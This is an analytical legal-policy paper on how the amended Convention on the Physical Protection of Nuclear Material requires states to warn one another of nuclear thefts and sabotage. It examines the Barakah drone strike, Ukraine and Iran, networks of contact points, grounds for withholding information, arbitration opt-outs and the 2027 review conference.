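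It is also unclear whether the exclusion frees the attacked state from warning its neighbours. On one reading it does not, because the exclusion covers the activities of armed forces, and a regulator's phone call to a neighbouring country is not such an activity. On the other, the state has no duty to warn, because the duty depends on sabotage having taken place, and an air raid that the Convention does not govern cannot be sabotage under it.

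The first reading better suits the duty's purpose, since radiation is equally dangerous whoever caused its release. But the Amendment's general design supports the second. Mayhew (2025) writes in *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* that the amended Convention focuses on attackers other than states, and argues that parties could work out how to deal with attacks by states without changing the text. Parties could use the April 2027 review conference to settle whether an attacked state must still send a warning.

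Under the law of war, Article 56 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, prohibits attacking a nuclear power station if the attack may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, with a narrow exception for stations that directly support military operations. The Lieber Institute's *The Attack at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant and Additional Protocol I* explains that the prohibition depends on the risk beforehand, so an attacker can break it even if no radiation escapes. Article 56 does not require the attacked state to warn anyone. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, according to Mayhew's list of treaty members, but more general rules protecting civilians still bind them.

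### The drone strike at Barakah

On the morning of 17 May 2026, a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Unit 3, one of the plant's four reactors, lost outside power and had to rely on emergency diesel generators. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. The UAE's defence ministry said its forces had intercepted two other drones, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

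The UAE informed the IAEA on the same day, and the Agency then posted the main facts on X (World Nuclear News, *IAEA concern after drone strike close to Barakah nuclear power plant*). Rafael Mariano Grossi, the Agency's Director General, spoke to the UAE's foreign minister by phone soon after the attack. By Monday the Agency had heard that Unit 3 had its outside power back, according to UN News' *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant* (2026).

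There is less evidence about what the UAE told its neighbours. At an emergency UN Security Council meeting that week, Bahrain's delegate said that the UAE had immediately contacted the IAEA and neighbouring countries. The UN's meeting summary, *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, does not list those countries or specify how and when the UAE contacted them. Bahrain is friendly to the UAE and was praising it at the time, but as a country in the region it was also in a position to know.

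The strike fits the Amendment's definition of sabotage well, leaving aside who launched it. Grossi later said that the attackers had "carefully targeted" the plant, according to Kurdistan24's *UAE Nuclear Plant "Carefully Targeted" in Drone Attack*. He explained in the briefing to the Security Council that losing the plant's power lines could make a reactor core more likely to melt (UN Web TV, *Rafael Mariano Grossi (IAEA) on the situation in the Middle East*). In the worst case, people several hundred kilometres away might have to evacuate, shelter or take iodine. Parts of Qatar and Saudi Arabia are well within that distance.

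The UAE has accepted the Amendment, but Article 5(3)(b) probably did not require it to warn anyone. The diesel generators were working and radiation was normal, so the UAE could reasonably have concluded that a release into another country was possible but not likely. It seems to have told its neighbours anyway, but this is weak evidence that Article 5(3) changes what governments do.

Nobody seems to have cited Article 5. Grossi praised the UAE for its "timely and regular technical information" without mentioning the Convention, and the summary of the Security Council meeting does not mention it either. On 5 June the IAEA's Board held an extraordinary meeting about the attack at the request of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. The UAE appealed there to the UN Charter and the law of war. Its own summary, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Calls for Strengthened International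 Protection of Peaceful Nuclear Facilities* (2026), does not mention the Convention. In October the IAEA sent a team of experts, who concentrated on the plant's response and the UAE's national emergency arrangements.

Whether Article 2(4)(b) excluded the attack depends on who carried it out. The American delegate at the Security Council blamed Iran, acting directly or through proxies. The UAE blamed pro-Iranian militants in Iraq, according to the AFP report *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"* in Space War. If Iran's armed forces launched the drones as part of the war in the region, the exclusion covers the strike. If militants acted on their own, it probably does not. If a militia was fighting on Iran's side, the law of war would decide whether it counted as armed forces. The UAE called the attack terrorism, which the Amendment was written to address, but did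 not say that the Amendment applied.

If the drones did come from Iraq, the Convention would not have required Iraqi officials to warn the UAE even if they had known of the plan. Iraq is bound only by the 1979 text, which has no duty to pass on threats of sabotage. The published accounts do not suggest that Iraqi officials knew.

### Ukraine's nuclear plants

Ukraine and Russia have both accepted the Amendment, so membership was not a problem in Ukraine. On 24 February 2022 Ukraine informed the IAEA that Russian forces had taken control of the Chernobyl site. On 4 March Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant after fighting in which a projectile hit a training building. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*, this was the first armed attack on an operating civil nuclear power plant. The attack damaged none of the six reactors and released no radioactive material. Ukraine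 kept reporting to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Update 91*, for example, describes a report from Ukraine that shelling had damaged radiation monitors at the plant.

The first exclusion in Article 2(4)(b) plainly covers the seizure of the plants, since Russian troops seized them during an armed conflict. Ukraine's messages may therefore have gone beyond what the Convention required. Nothing in the accounts of these messages suggests that Ukraine relied on Article 5.

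The duty to inform under Article 5(3)(b) is also hard to carry out at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, because it falls on the party where the sabotage takes place, which is Ukraine, while Russia controls the plant and much of the information about it. After drone attacks in April 2024, the plant told IAEA experts stationed there, who went to three of the affected places and confirmed the damage, according to UN News' *Attacks on Ukrainian nuclear facilities 'must cease immediately'*. On another occasion, the Agency passed on a report from the plant's Russian-run administration that a drone strike had killed a driver, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA to inspect lab near Zaporizhzhia NPP after reported attack*. Other governments could learn of these attacks from the Agency's public statements, without a notice from either Ukraine or Russia.

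The parties had an obvious chance to deal with such problems at their first review conference under the Amendment, which opened on 28 March 2022, when Russian forces still held both Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia. The parties agreed that the text was adequate, and the conference closed on 1 April, the day after Ukrainian staff regained control of Chernobyl.

### Iran

The United States and Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz, Isfahan and Arak in June 2025, and new military strikes on Iran began in early 2026. The IAEA's emergency centre tried to reach Iran's nuclear regulator, but on 2 March Grossi told the Board that there had been "no response so far", according to the IAEA's record of his statement. He called this line of communication indispensable. He also said that the IAEA had no indication that any nuclear facility had been hit, and that radiation in the countries bordering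 Iran had not risen above its usual level.

Iran did not breach Article 5 by staying silent, because it is not a party to the CPPNM. Even a party would probably have owed its neighbours no warning, since there was no sign of damage to a nuclear site or of radiation crossing a border. The attackers were also the armed forces of states at war, whose activities Article 2(4)(b) excludes from the Convention. A release of radiation would have been different, because Iran has been a party to the Early Notification Convention since 2000, according to the IAEA's factsheet on the country.

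Grossi's statement did not explain the silence. The regulator's staff may have had no working telephones, or the government may have told them not to answer. Some contact had resumed by early June 2026, when the IAEA's statement to its Board reported a routine inspection at Bushehr.

While Iran was silent, its neighbours could rely on their own radiation monitors to detect a release. Those monitors would be very unlikely to detect the theft of any of Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA has been unable to check since the attacks of June 2025.

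## Who sends and receives the notice?

A government that cannot detect a theft abroad depends on another government to report it. Article 5(1) is meant to make reporting easier. Each party must tell the others in advance which of its offices to contact, and most seem to have done so. But the Convention does not require that office to be staffed at night, or require governments to send their warnings there.

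### From a central authority to a point of contact

The IAEA's answers to common questions quote both versions of Article 5(1). The 1979 text requires each party to tell the others, directly or through the Agency, who its "Central Authority and Point of Contact" is. Whoever fills that role must be responsible for the physical protection of nuclear material and for "coordinating recovery and response operations" if someone removes, uses or alters the material without authority, or credibly threatens to. The Amendment requires only a "point of contact in relation to matters within the scope of this Convention".

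The old wording suits a country where one body both oversees the guards and leads the search for stolen material, but few governments work like that. Typically, a nuclear regulator sets the rules for guarding a site, and the police or the army search for what was stolen. The old wording is also awkward for a small island state that has no nuclear material for a central authority to protect, though it, like any government, can name an office to pass on messages.

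The new wording also covers more subjects than the 1979 wording, which concerns only nuclear material. A call about a plot to blow up a reactor's cooling pumps clearly falls within the scope of the amended Convention, and so does a question about extraditing a suspect.

The drawback of a point of contact is that a caller no longer knows what the office can do. If State B calls a central authority set up under the 1979 text, it should reach people who can start a search. A point of contact under the Amendment might be an office in the foreign ministry that has never dealt with the police. Article 2A(2) of the amended Convention requires each party to have a competent authority for its rules on physical protection, but that authority doesn't have to coordinate recovery, and Article 5(1) no longer requires a party to identify it to other governments. The delegates of 2005 passed the new Article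 5 without comment, so the conference records contain no explanation for dropping the central authority.

Both wordings still apply, because under the ordinary rules of treaty law a state that has accepted an amendment remains bound by the old text towards a state that has not. Jordan and Saudi Arabia have accepted the Amendment, but their neighbour Iraq has not. Strictly, Jordan must give Iraq the name of a central authority as well as a point of contact, while it must give Saudi Arabia only a point of contact. In practice, the IAEA keeps one list for everybody.

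### What the accident treaty requires

Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention in 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It also requires its parties to name contacts, but its rule, in Article 7, is stricter and covers several practical matters that neither version of Article 5(1) mentions.

| | CPPNM, 1979 | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | CPPNM as amended, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
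| Whom must a party name? | A central authority and point of contact | Competent authorities and a point of contact | A point of contact |
| What is the contact for? | Protecting nuclear material and coordinating its recovery | Sending and receiving accident notices | Any matter under the Convention |
| Must the contact be available at all times? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Must a party report changes? | Not stated | Yes, promptly | Not stated |
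| Must the IAEA keep an up-to-date list? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

The negotiators of the Amendment could have copied these rules, which had been in force for almost two decades by 2005. They may have thought the rules unnecessary because much of the business under the CPPNM, such as extradition, takes months, whereas a radioactive cloud can reach another country within hours. But a theft can also require a fast response. In the invented case of the missing cans, the technician was about half an hour's drive from State B. A warning that arrived on Friday evening and went unread until Monday would be of little use to the police there.

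### The list in Vienna

The IAEA keeps the list of contacts on its Nuclear Security Information Portal (NUSEC), the password-protected website that also holds the parties' laws. The site mainly stores documents and carries announcements. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), the Agency posted 60 announcements there in the year to June 2025, and the site also stores the papers of the 2022 review conference.

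Because the list is not public, outsiders cannot tell how many of the contacts are regulators, ministries or police forces, or whether an entry gives a named official, a switchboard or a shared email address. Some secrecy is reasonable. The IAEA also restricts the contact details in its manual for radiation emergencies, to keep those channels free for emergency use, and a list of the people who coordinate the protection of a country's uranium could be useful to a thief. The IAEA could still publish the number of contacts of each type without naming anyone.

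States had designated 138 points of contact and central authorities by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025*. The Convention had 165 parties at the time, which suggests that about 84 per cent of them had named someone.

That percentage is an upper limit because the IAEA counts designations rather than parties, and a party that names one office as its central authority and another as its point of contact may count twice. If every listed party had done so, the 138 designations would represent only 69 parties, or 42 per cent. The real share is probably much closer to 84 per cent, since the Amendment calls for only one contact and many governments would give both roles to the same office.

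By either count, at least 27 parties are missing from the list. The published figures don't show that these are the 27 parties that have not accepted the Amendment, even though the Amendment now has 138 parties too. Both versions of the treaty include the duty to name a contact, so staying outside the Amendment does not exempt a party from it.

A party missing from the IAEA's list has not necessarily broken Article 5(1), which allows it to tell the other parties directly who its contact is. But that would mean informing 164 parties instead of sending one letter to the IAEA. It seems more likely that most of the missing parties have not got round to naming a contact, or think they don't need one because they have no nuclear material. A country without nuclear material still needs a contact, because stolen uranium can pass through it.

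The published figures are less useful for judging whether the entries are correct. In 2024, 45 states sent the Agency new details, including one that had never named a contact before, so roughly two thirds of the list stayed the same. An unchanged entry may be accurate, or it may give the telephone number of an official who retired years ago.

Progress on the gaps is slow. In 2024, one state joined the Convention (Liberia, in September) and one state named a contact for the first time. The IAEA does not identify the state that named a contact, but whether or not it was Liberia, the number of parties without one probably did not fall.

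Parties comply with Article 5(1) better than with Article 14(1), which requires them to inform the IAEA of the laws that give effect to the treaty. Only 84 states had done so by the end of 2024. Naming a contact office is less work than collecting and explaining legislation, and it reveals less about how a country guards its sites. The Agency relies mainly on persuasion for both duties. For 2025, it planned to "further encourage" parties to name their contacts, although the treaty had required them to do so since 1987.

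A newer count probably exists, since the IAEA (2026) expected its Board to discuss the *Nuclear Security Review 2026* in the first week of March 2026. If 2025 resembled 2024, the total will have changed very little.

### The annual meeting

The IAEA held its tenth annual meeting for representatives of the parties, also called the Points of Contact Meeting, on 19 and 20 November 2024. According to the IAEA's contribution to a United Nations report on measures against terrorism, 95 people from 59 parties attended. Almost two thirds of the parties sent nobody. If the Agency has held the meeting every year, the series began in about 2015, nearly three decades after the Convention came into force.

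The participants discussed the roles of points of contact and competent authorities, the duty to report national laws, and their experiences and difficulties in carrying out the treaty. The IAEA's public accounts do not describe those experiences, so it is unclear whether anyone spoke about sending or receiving a real warning.

The meeting may do more good than its agenda suggests, because an official who has to report an embarrassing theft will find the call easier if they have already met the person receiving it. On the next two days, the IAEA held a second meeting to encourage more states to join the Amendment. It was also open to countries outside the Convention, which are not on the list of contacts and have few other chances to meet the people who are.

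Representatives met again in November 2025 and on 29 September 2026. The 2026 meeting focused on improving information sharing. The IAEA does not appear to have published any decisions or conclusions from it. Any proposals from the meeting could still go to the review conference in April 2027.

### How a warning travels

A warning about stolen material has to pass through at least four parties, and Article 5 regulates only one of the steps. The laboratory tells its own government, which decides what has happened and which states are concerned. The government then contacts those states, and the office that receives the message alerts the police and border guards who can act on it.

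National law governs the first step, and some countries set a deadline far more exact than anything in the Convention. In the United States, under section 74.11 of the federal nuclear regulations, a licence holder with a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 must report any loss or theft of nuclear material within one hour of discovering it. The report goes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 24-hour operations centre.

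The second step may take the longest. Suppose that in the invented case, State A's regulator took the laboratory's call, the police had the camera footage, another agency had the border records, and the foreign ministry knew how State B was likely to react. The point of contact need not be any of these offices, and it may be the last to hear. Article 5(1) also does not give the contact the power to send a warning on its own authority, so State B may have to wait for a minister to approve the message.

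To notify State B, State A can look up its point of contact on NUSEC, but it does not have to go through that contact, because Article 5(2) does not mention the point of contact. State A would also satisfy the Convention if its regulator called its counterpart in State B, its police sent a message through Interpol, or its ambassador visited State B's foreign ministry.

This freedom is useful when two governments already have a working channel, but it also means that State B can't rely on a warning reaching the office it named to receive one. A duty officer in another ministry may not know how serious a theft of 3.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is, or whom to alert. If State A's police and diplomats both make contact, State B may spend time working out whether they are reporting the same theft.

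The last step, passing the message on within State B, is again up to the national government. State B's contact may be a civil servant with no authority over border posts. The Convention does not require State B to have a plan for this step, although a prudent government would have one.

Countries outside the Convention are harder to reach. State C, the non-party in the invented case, has no duty to name a contact, so State A would probably have to go through an embassy. It would probably have to do the same for any party that has never given the IAEA or State A the name of a contact.

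The IAEA does not seem to have published a standard form for Article 5 notices either. It has circulated a template for a much less urgent task, which states drew up to help parties report their laws under Article 14(1). Its use is voluntary. The ITDB also has an online notification form. A form for thefts could be short, with fields for the type and amount of material, its enrichment, the kind of container, when it was last seen, and a telephone number that an expert will answer. Officials would then not have to decide under pressure which details matter.

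### The emergency centre

The IAEA already runs a system with most of what Article 5 lacks. Its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna takes reports of radiation emergencies from national authorities, and it has an operations manual and a restricted website, USIE, for exchanging messages. The centre tried to reach Iran's regulator during the strikes of early 2026.

The IAEA's *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2017) covers deliberate acts as well as accidents. It applies to an "actual, potential or perceived" emergency, whether the cause is an accident, a natural disaster, negligence or a "nuclear security event". Eighteen organisations sponsor the plan, including Interpol, Europol and the World Health Organization.

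Under the plan, the IAEA receives reports from a state's designated authority and checks any unconfirmed report. It sets up direct communication with the reporting state and any affected states, then shares the information with the other organisations in the plan. If one of those organisations hears of an emergency first, it informs the IAEA and the others.

Sabotage that releases radiation fits this system well, and a state would have little reason to look for a separate CPPNM channel after it. Theft fits less clearly. Fresh highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, so two stolen cans of it may endanger nobody's health for months, and after that only if the buyer makes a weapon. A government could call that a "potential" emergency, or it could equally treat it as a police matter. Stolen plutonium or spent fuel would fit more clearly, because either could seriously harm people if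 a thief opened the container.

The two systems also have separate legal foundations. According to the Joint Plan, the operations manual sets out how to communicate with contacts named under the Early Notification Convention and its companion treaty on assistance, both from 1986. It also covers users of the international scale for rating nuclear events. The plan's description of the manual does not mention CPPNM contacts. In some countries one regulator is probably the contact under both systems and could send a theft warning through USIE. There is no public evidence that any state has sent an Article 5 notice this way, or that the IAEA has asked states to do so.

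A government might also prefer to call a neighbour directly instead of telling the IAEA, because the Joint Plan provides for the IAEA to share reports with 17 other organisations. Sharing a report that widely helps if the public needs to stay indoors, but if detectives are quietly following a suspect, it creates many more chances for the news to leak.

### Has anyone tested the contacts?

The amended Convention expects governments to rehearse their domestic response to a theft. The IAEA's *Developing a Nuclear Security Contingency Plan for Nuclear Facilities* quotes one of the treaty's Fundamental Principles, under which "all license holders and authorities concerned" should prepare contingency plans and exercise them appropriately. Parties are required to apply these principles only as far as is reasonable and practicable, and this one does not mention foreign governments. A laboratory and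 its local police could practise searching for stolen material every year without ever contacting a neighbouring country.

In 2024 and 2025 the IAEA held regional workshops on the Convention in Luang Prabang, Rio de Janeiro, Havana and Dar es Salaam, where participants worked through invented scenarios. The *Nuclear Security Report 2025* describes these exercises as high-level policy discussions that illustrate why states should join the treaty and carry it out. They may well teach ministers what a point of contact is for, but they do not show whether the contacts respond.

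The emergency system does have such tests, a series of drills called ConvEx that the IAEA runs under the two 1986 conventions. The simplest drills check whether national contacts can be reached and how fast they respond. Others test larger parts of the system, and the 2017 edition of the Joint Plan added one for the procedures the international organisations use among themselves.

The IAEA's public reports don't describe a comparable drill for Article 5 contacts. The Agency or the parties may have held one privately, since much of this work is confidential. If not, a first test would take few resources. The IAEA could message every contact on the list one weekend, wait 24 hours, and publish only the share that replied.

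## When may a state keep a theft to itself, and what follows if it breaks the duty?

A state may prefer not to tell others about a theft, and the Convention gives it several lawful grounds for keeping quiet. No official body checks whether those grounds apply. The state must use these exceptions in good faith, so it cannot ignore the duty whenever it likes. But a neighbour that suspects a breach can do little about it.

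### Grounds for silence

| Ground | Provision | What the state may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| No other state appears to it to be concerned | Article 5(2)(a) | The whole notice |
| National law forbids disclosure | Article 6(2) | The information the law covers |
| Disclosure would harm the state's security or the protection of nuclear material or facilities | Article 6(2) | The harmful information |
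| The material is military | Article 2(5) | The whole notice |

A government that decides no other state is concerned doesn't have to inform anyone. It doesn't have to record or explain this decision either. A neighbour that hears of the theft a year later can't easily tell whether the government misjudged the danger or never considered it. Silence is easiest to defend when the police have already recovered the material or when the quantity is tiny.

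National law is a more unusual excuse. Article 6(2) of the CPPNM releases a state from providing information that it is "not permitted to communicate pursuant to national law". By contrast, the general rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) is that a state may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The laws most likely to trigger the CPPNM exception are those on official secrets and criminal investigations. Article 6(2) does not require such a law to predate the CPPNM or serve a particular purpose, so a parliament could widen the exception by passing a broader secrecy law.

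Article 6(2) also lets a state withhold information that would jeopardise its security or the physical protection of nuclear material. The Amendment extends this to the physical protection of nuclear facilities. Suppose that in the invented case of the missing cans, the technician left by a side door with a broken alarm. State A could keep quiet about the door until the alarm worked again, since the detail might help another thief. It could also withhold the name of an informant or the contents of an intercepted message.

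These exceptions apply to particular pieces of information. If a court has forbidden the release of the camera footage, State A can still tell State B that 3.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are missing. The harder case is when a government argues that the theft itself must stay secret. It might say that the news would show its enemies how poorly it guards its stores, or that a leak would warn the thieves that detectives were following them. The second argument is more convincing, but it no longer holds once the thieves know that the police are looking for them.

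The exclusion of military material is much broader, because it puts the material outside the Convention, so states have no duty under it to inform others of a theft. The amended preamble, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, instead records an understanding that military material receives "stringent physical protection" and will continue to.

Article 2(5) covers material "used or retained" for military purposes, so plutonium in storage can count as military even if no weapon contains it. The state that owns it decides when it stops being military. At the 2022 review conference, for example, the United States said it was still working with the IAEA to verify the disposition of 40 tonnes of excess plutonium (Davenport, 2022, *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty*). Other governments might well consider excess plutonium peaceful, but the Convention gives them no procedure for settling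 the question.

Some sites hold both military and civilian nuclear material. Article 2(5) excludes the whole facility, which removes the duty to warn of sabotage there. Civilian uranium at the site is still nuclear material used for peaceful purposes, so the duty to report its theft should still apply, though a government that wanted to stay silent would probably argue otherwise.

### Warnings given in confidence

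A government that fears publicity can send its warning in confidence. Article 6(1) then requires the receiving party to take appropriate measures, consistent with its national law, to keep the warning confidential. This weakens the case for telling no other state, since State A can tell State B's police about the theft without making it public.

The Amendment adds a stricter rule. A party that receives information in confidence from another party may pass it to third parties "only with the consent" of the party that sent it. This is one of the firmest sentences in Articles 5 and 6, and it restricts sharing.

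The consent rule can conflict with the duty to inform. Suppose State A warns State B in confidence, and State B concludes that the stolen uranium is on its way to a seaport in State C. Article 5(2)(a) applies to any party that knows of a theft, so State B should inform State C. But Article 6(1) forbids State B to pass on what State A said until State A agrees. State B can ask for consent, which takes time, or rely on facts its own police have found, which the rule does not cover. A sensible sender would consent in the original message and list the states that may see the information.

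The Convention does not define "third parties", but the phrase seems to include the IAEA and Interpol as well as other governments. State C is not a party, so the rule does not bind it. The Amendment requires only that "steps shall be taken" to protect information that parties give to non-parties in confidence, so State A would have to get State C to promise confidentiality.

The consent rule probably makes governments more willing to share details, because they keep control over who else sees them. It also means that a notice can serve its purpose without outsiders learning of it, which is one reason outsiders so seldom see states carry out the duty.

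### How much of the duty is left?

On a sceptical reading, Article 5 establishes that states should warn each other about a theft but leaves the decision to them. The government decides which states are concerned, which steps are appropriate, how soon is possible and whether to involve the IAEA. Its parliament decides what the law forbids it to share, and its defence ministry decides what is military. A government with competent lawyers could therefore find a legal reason to keep almost any theft to itself.

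A state's discretion under a treaty has limits. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 31 requires them to interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose. One stated purpose of the amended CPPNM is to help parties cooperate against nuclear crime. Interpreting the treaty to let a party stay silent whenever a theft embarrassed it would defeat that purpose.

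The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, considered a similar clause in 2008. Djibouti had asked France for the file on the death of a French judge. France refused under a treaty between the two countries that let a state refuse a request if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The Court held that the clause gave France very considerable discretion, but that France still had to use it in good faith. It accepted that France had grounds to refuse, but ruled that France had broken another article of the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons.

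The CPPNM doesn't require a state to give reasons for its silence, so a government that stays silent under Article 5 is in an easier position than France was. But its position is harder in another respect, because the clause in the French treaty depended on what the state itself considered harmful, whereas Article 6(2) refers to information that "would jeopardize" security, without adding "in its view". The Amendment does include "in its view" in Article 5(3)(b), on sabotage. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ treated a security exception without such words as one it could assess for itself. A court could therefore assess whether disclosure would have endangered State A, and "would" requires more than a remote possibility.

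Good faith rules out some excuses. State A can't relabel civilian uranium as military after someone has stolen it, or pass a secrecy law to hide a particular theft. It also can't claim that the theft didn't appear to concern State B when State A's own border records show the technician's car entering State B.

The good-faith reading is the better one, but it constrains states less than its supporters might hope. At hour 26 in the invented case, State A would struggle to find an honest reason for hiding the theft from State B. But if a few grams of low-enriched uranium disappeared from a university far from any border, the same government could lawfully say nothing. Many real cases will fall between these two, and the government's own judgement will usually decide them, because an accuser would need to see its internal papers to show bad faith.

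### What happens after a breach

If State A breaks the duty, the Convention imposes no penalty. It also sets no deadline in hours and provides no inspectors, no committee to receive complaints and no procedure for suspending a party. The IAEA, as depositary, has no power to rule that a party has broken its obligations.

Under general international law, a state that violates a treaty must stop the violation and repair the harm it has caused, so State B could demand the missing information, an apology or compensation. To win compensation, State B would have to show that an earlier warning would have prevented some of the damage. That would be difficult in the invented case, because the technician had crossed the border nine days before anyone in State A noticed the shortage.

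State B also has to find out about the theft. If the uranium never turns up and State A says nothing, State B won't know that it has a complaint.

### Arbitration and the International Court of Justice

If State B does find out, Article 17 requires the two governments to consult first and try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. If that fails, either can ask for arbitration or take the case to the ICJ. If they choose arbitration but can't agree within six months how to organise it, either can ask the President of the ICJ or the Secretary-General of the United Nations to appoint the arbitrators. If their requests conflict, the one to the Secretary-General takes priority.

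A ruling would probably come long after the search for the uranium had ended. It might still help with future thefts, because it could define "as soon as possible" or "concerned".

However, Article 17(3) allows a state to opt out of one or both procedures when it joins. By January 2022, 37 of the Convention's 164 parties had done so at least in part, according to a count of the IAEA's list of declarations. A May 2024 copy of *Verdrag inzake de fysieke beveiliging van kernmateriaal en kerninstallaties*, from the Dutch government database Verdragenbank, shows the same 37.

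| Position on Article 17(2) | Number of parties | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Reject both arbitration and the ICJ | 31 | Including China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Spain |
| Reject the ICJ, but do not expressly reject all arbitration | 4 | Cuba, El Salvador, Euratom, France |
| Opted out when signing, with no confirmation listed at ratification | 2 | Romania, South Africa |

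The opt-outs of Romania and South Africa may have no effect, because the general law of treaties requires a state to confirm an earlier reservation when it ratifies. Euratom's position is mostly technical, because only states can appear before the ICJ and Euratom accepts arbitration.

The United States is not among the 37, but when it accepted the Amendment in 2015, it opted out for disputes about the Amendment, according to Overheid.nl. That opt-out clearly covers the duties on sabotage, which exist only in the Amendment. It may also cover the duty to report thefts, which dates from 1979 and which the Amendment restates, but that is open to argument.

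Hungary, Mongolia, Bulgaria, Poland and the Soviet Union used to be on the list too, having all opted out in the 1980s. Hungary was the first to withdraw its opt-out, in November 1989, and Russia was the last, in July 2007. Belarus has kept the opt-out it inherited from the Soviet Union.

A state that has rejected a procedure can't use it against other parties either, so a case can go ahead only if both governments accept the same procedure. Without the 37, about 60 per cent of possible pairs of parties remain, but some of the missing pairs are neighbours. Iraq has not opted out, but Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye have, and its only other neighbour, Iran, is not a party. Iraq and its neighbours therefore can't take one another to court over an unreported theft. India and Pakistan have both opted out. Of the eight nuclear-armed parties, only Russia and the United Kingdom now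 accept Article 17 without reservation.

No party appears to have brought a case under Article 17 since the Convention came into force in 1987. An arbitration could have taken place in private, but the ICJ publishes its cases, and none seems to be based on this treaty. This may be because the parties have had few serious disputes. It may also be because governments rarely learn of each other's unreported thefts, and those that do prefer to complain quietly.

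### What the parties concluded in 2022

The parties can also review the treaty together. The amended Article 16 required one conference, five years after the Amendment took effect. COVID-19 delayed it until 2022, when 106 of the 129 parties to the Amendment met in Vienna. Case Lackner explains in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* that such a conference judges whether the text is adequate, not how each party has behaved. It was therefore not a forum for questioning a government that had kept quiet about a theft.

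One of the conference's four working sessions dealt with Articles 5 and 6. The IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022) records that eleven non-governmental organisations attended the conference, but does not list the working sessions among those open to them. The document's only conclusion about Article 5 is a paragraph reaffirming the importance of cooperation, including naming points of contact and exchanging information. It gives no example of a warning and doesn't mention any difficulty in sending one.

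The parties "urged" every party that had not yet sent the IAEA its national laws, as the convention requires, to do so "without further delay". They did not use such blunt language with the parties that had never named a point of contact.

There was little disagreement that the text was adequate. China and the United States both called the amended Convention adequate, and Pakistan described it as "fully adequate", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023). Russia's delegation in Vienna went furthest, saying that new amendments were not required and that there was "no need for broad interpretations" of the existing provisions. The other three statements, as quoted in the report, do not explicitly reject amendments, but a government that finds the text adequate is unlikely to propose one.

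Russia's remark about interpretation matters more for Article 5 than its remark about amendments, because the duty to inform depends on vague words such as "appropriate" and "concerned". If parties refuse to read those words broadly, the duty covers only the clearest cases.

### What analysts want in 2027

The Convention does not require any further review conferences, but a majority of the parties can ask for one at least five years after the last. In 2022, a majority asked for one within six years (Neakrase 2025, *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*). It is set for April 2027 in Vienna, almost as early as the Convention allows.

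Case Lackner argues that the parties should spend more of the 2027 conference discussing how the treaty works in practice. Preparations for the 2022 conference dealt largely with procedure, because it was the first under the amended text. Case Lackner also proposes regional consultations before the 2027 conference, since neighbouring states tend to care about each other's policies. This proposal would do more than the others to help states carry out the duty to inform, because states in the same region are the most likely to need each other's warnings. Officials could compare their secrecy laws, for instance, and find out before a theft which details each government would be unable to share.

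The same paper suggests drawing evidence for the review conference from the annual meetings of points of contact. The people who attend these meetings are usually more junior than the diplomats at a review conference, but closer to the work. Case Lackner would let non-governmental organisations contribute during the preparations too, before governments have fixed their positions, and would hold review conferences at regular intervals.

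*Accession to and Impact of the Amendment to the Convention* (Lazarev and Fisher, 2022) recommends that states hold exercises with their neighbours. The recommendation draws on a survey of 28 parties to the Amendment, most of which had used its provisions on cooperation, including the exchange of sensitive information. Twenty reported no difficulties in cooperating with other states, and six said they had no experience of it.

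The survey suggests that governments feel little need for firmer rules on sharing information, but it is weak evidence that the present rules work. The 28 respondents were fewer than a quarter of the parties at the time, and they assessed themselves. Only three had seen a criminal case involving the treaty's offences, so few can have had to decide whether to report a theft. Sharing sensitive information about training or guard systems is much easier than admitting that uranium is missing.

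### The case against firmer wording

An obvious remedy would be to amend Article 5 again, adding a deadline in hours, a duty to tell the IAEA and a duty to give reasons for withholding information. Case Lackner reports that most parties had little interest in another amendment in 2018 and 2019, and expects the same in 2027 unless circumstances change greatly. One reason was the flexibility of the existing language, which is convenient for a government that may one day have to warn its neighbours.

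The main objection in principle to mandatory disclosure is sovereignty. The 2022 conference restated that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security. When Pakistan accepted the Amendment, it declared that the Convention gives no basis for action that impinges on Pakistan's sovereign rights unless the Convention specifically provides for that action. A government that takes this view will not welcome a rule that forces it to disclose a failure at one of its sites while its police are still investigating.

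A stricter text might also bind fewer states. A new amendment would need 110 acceptances to take effect, and 27 parties still haven't accepted the last one. A new amendment would also create a third version of the treaty, and officials in an emergency would have to work out which one applied between their two countries.

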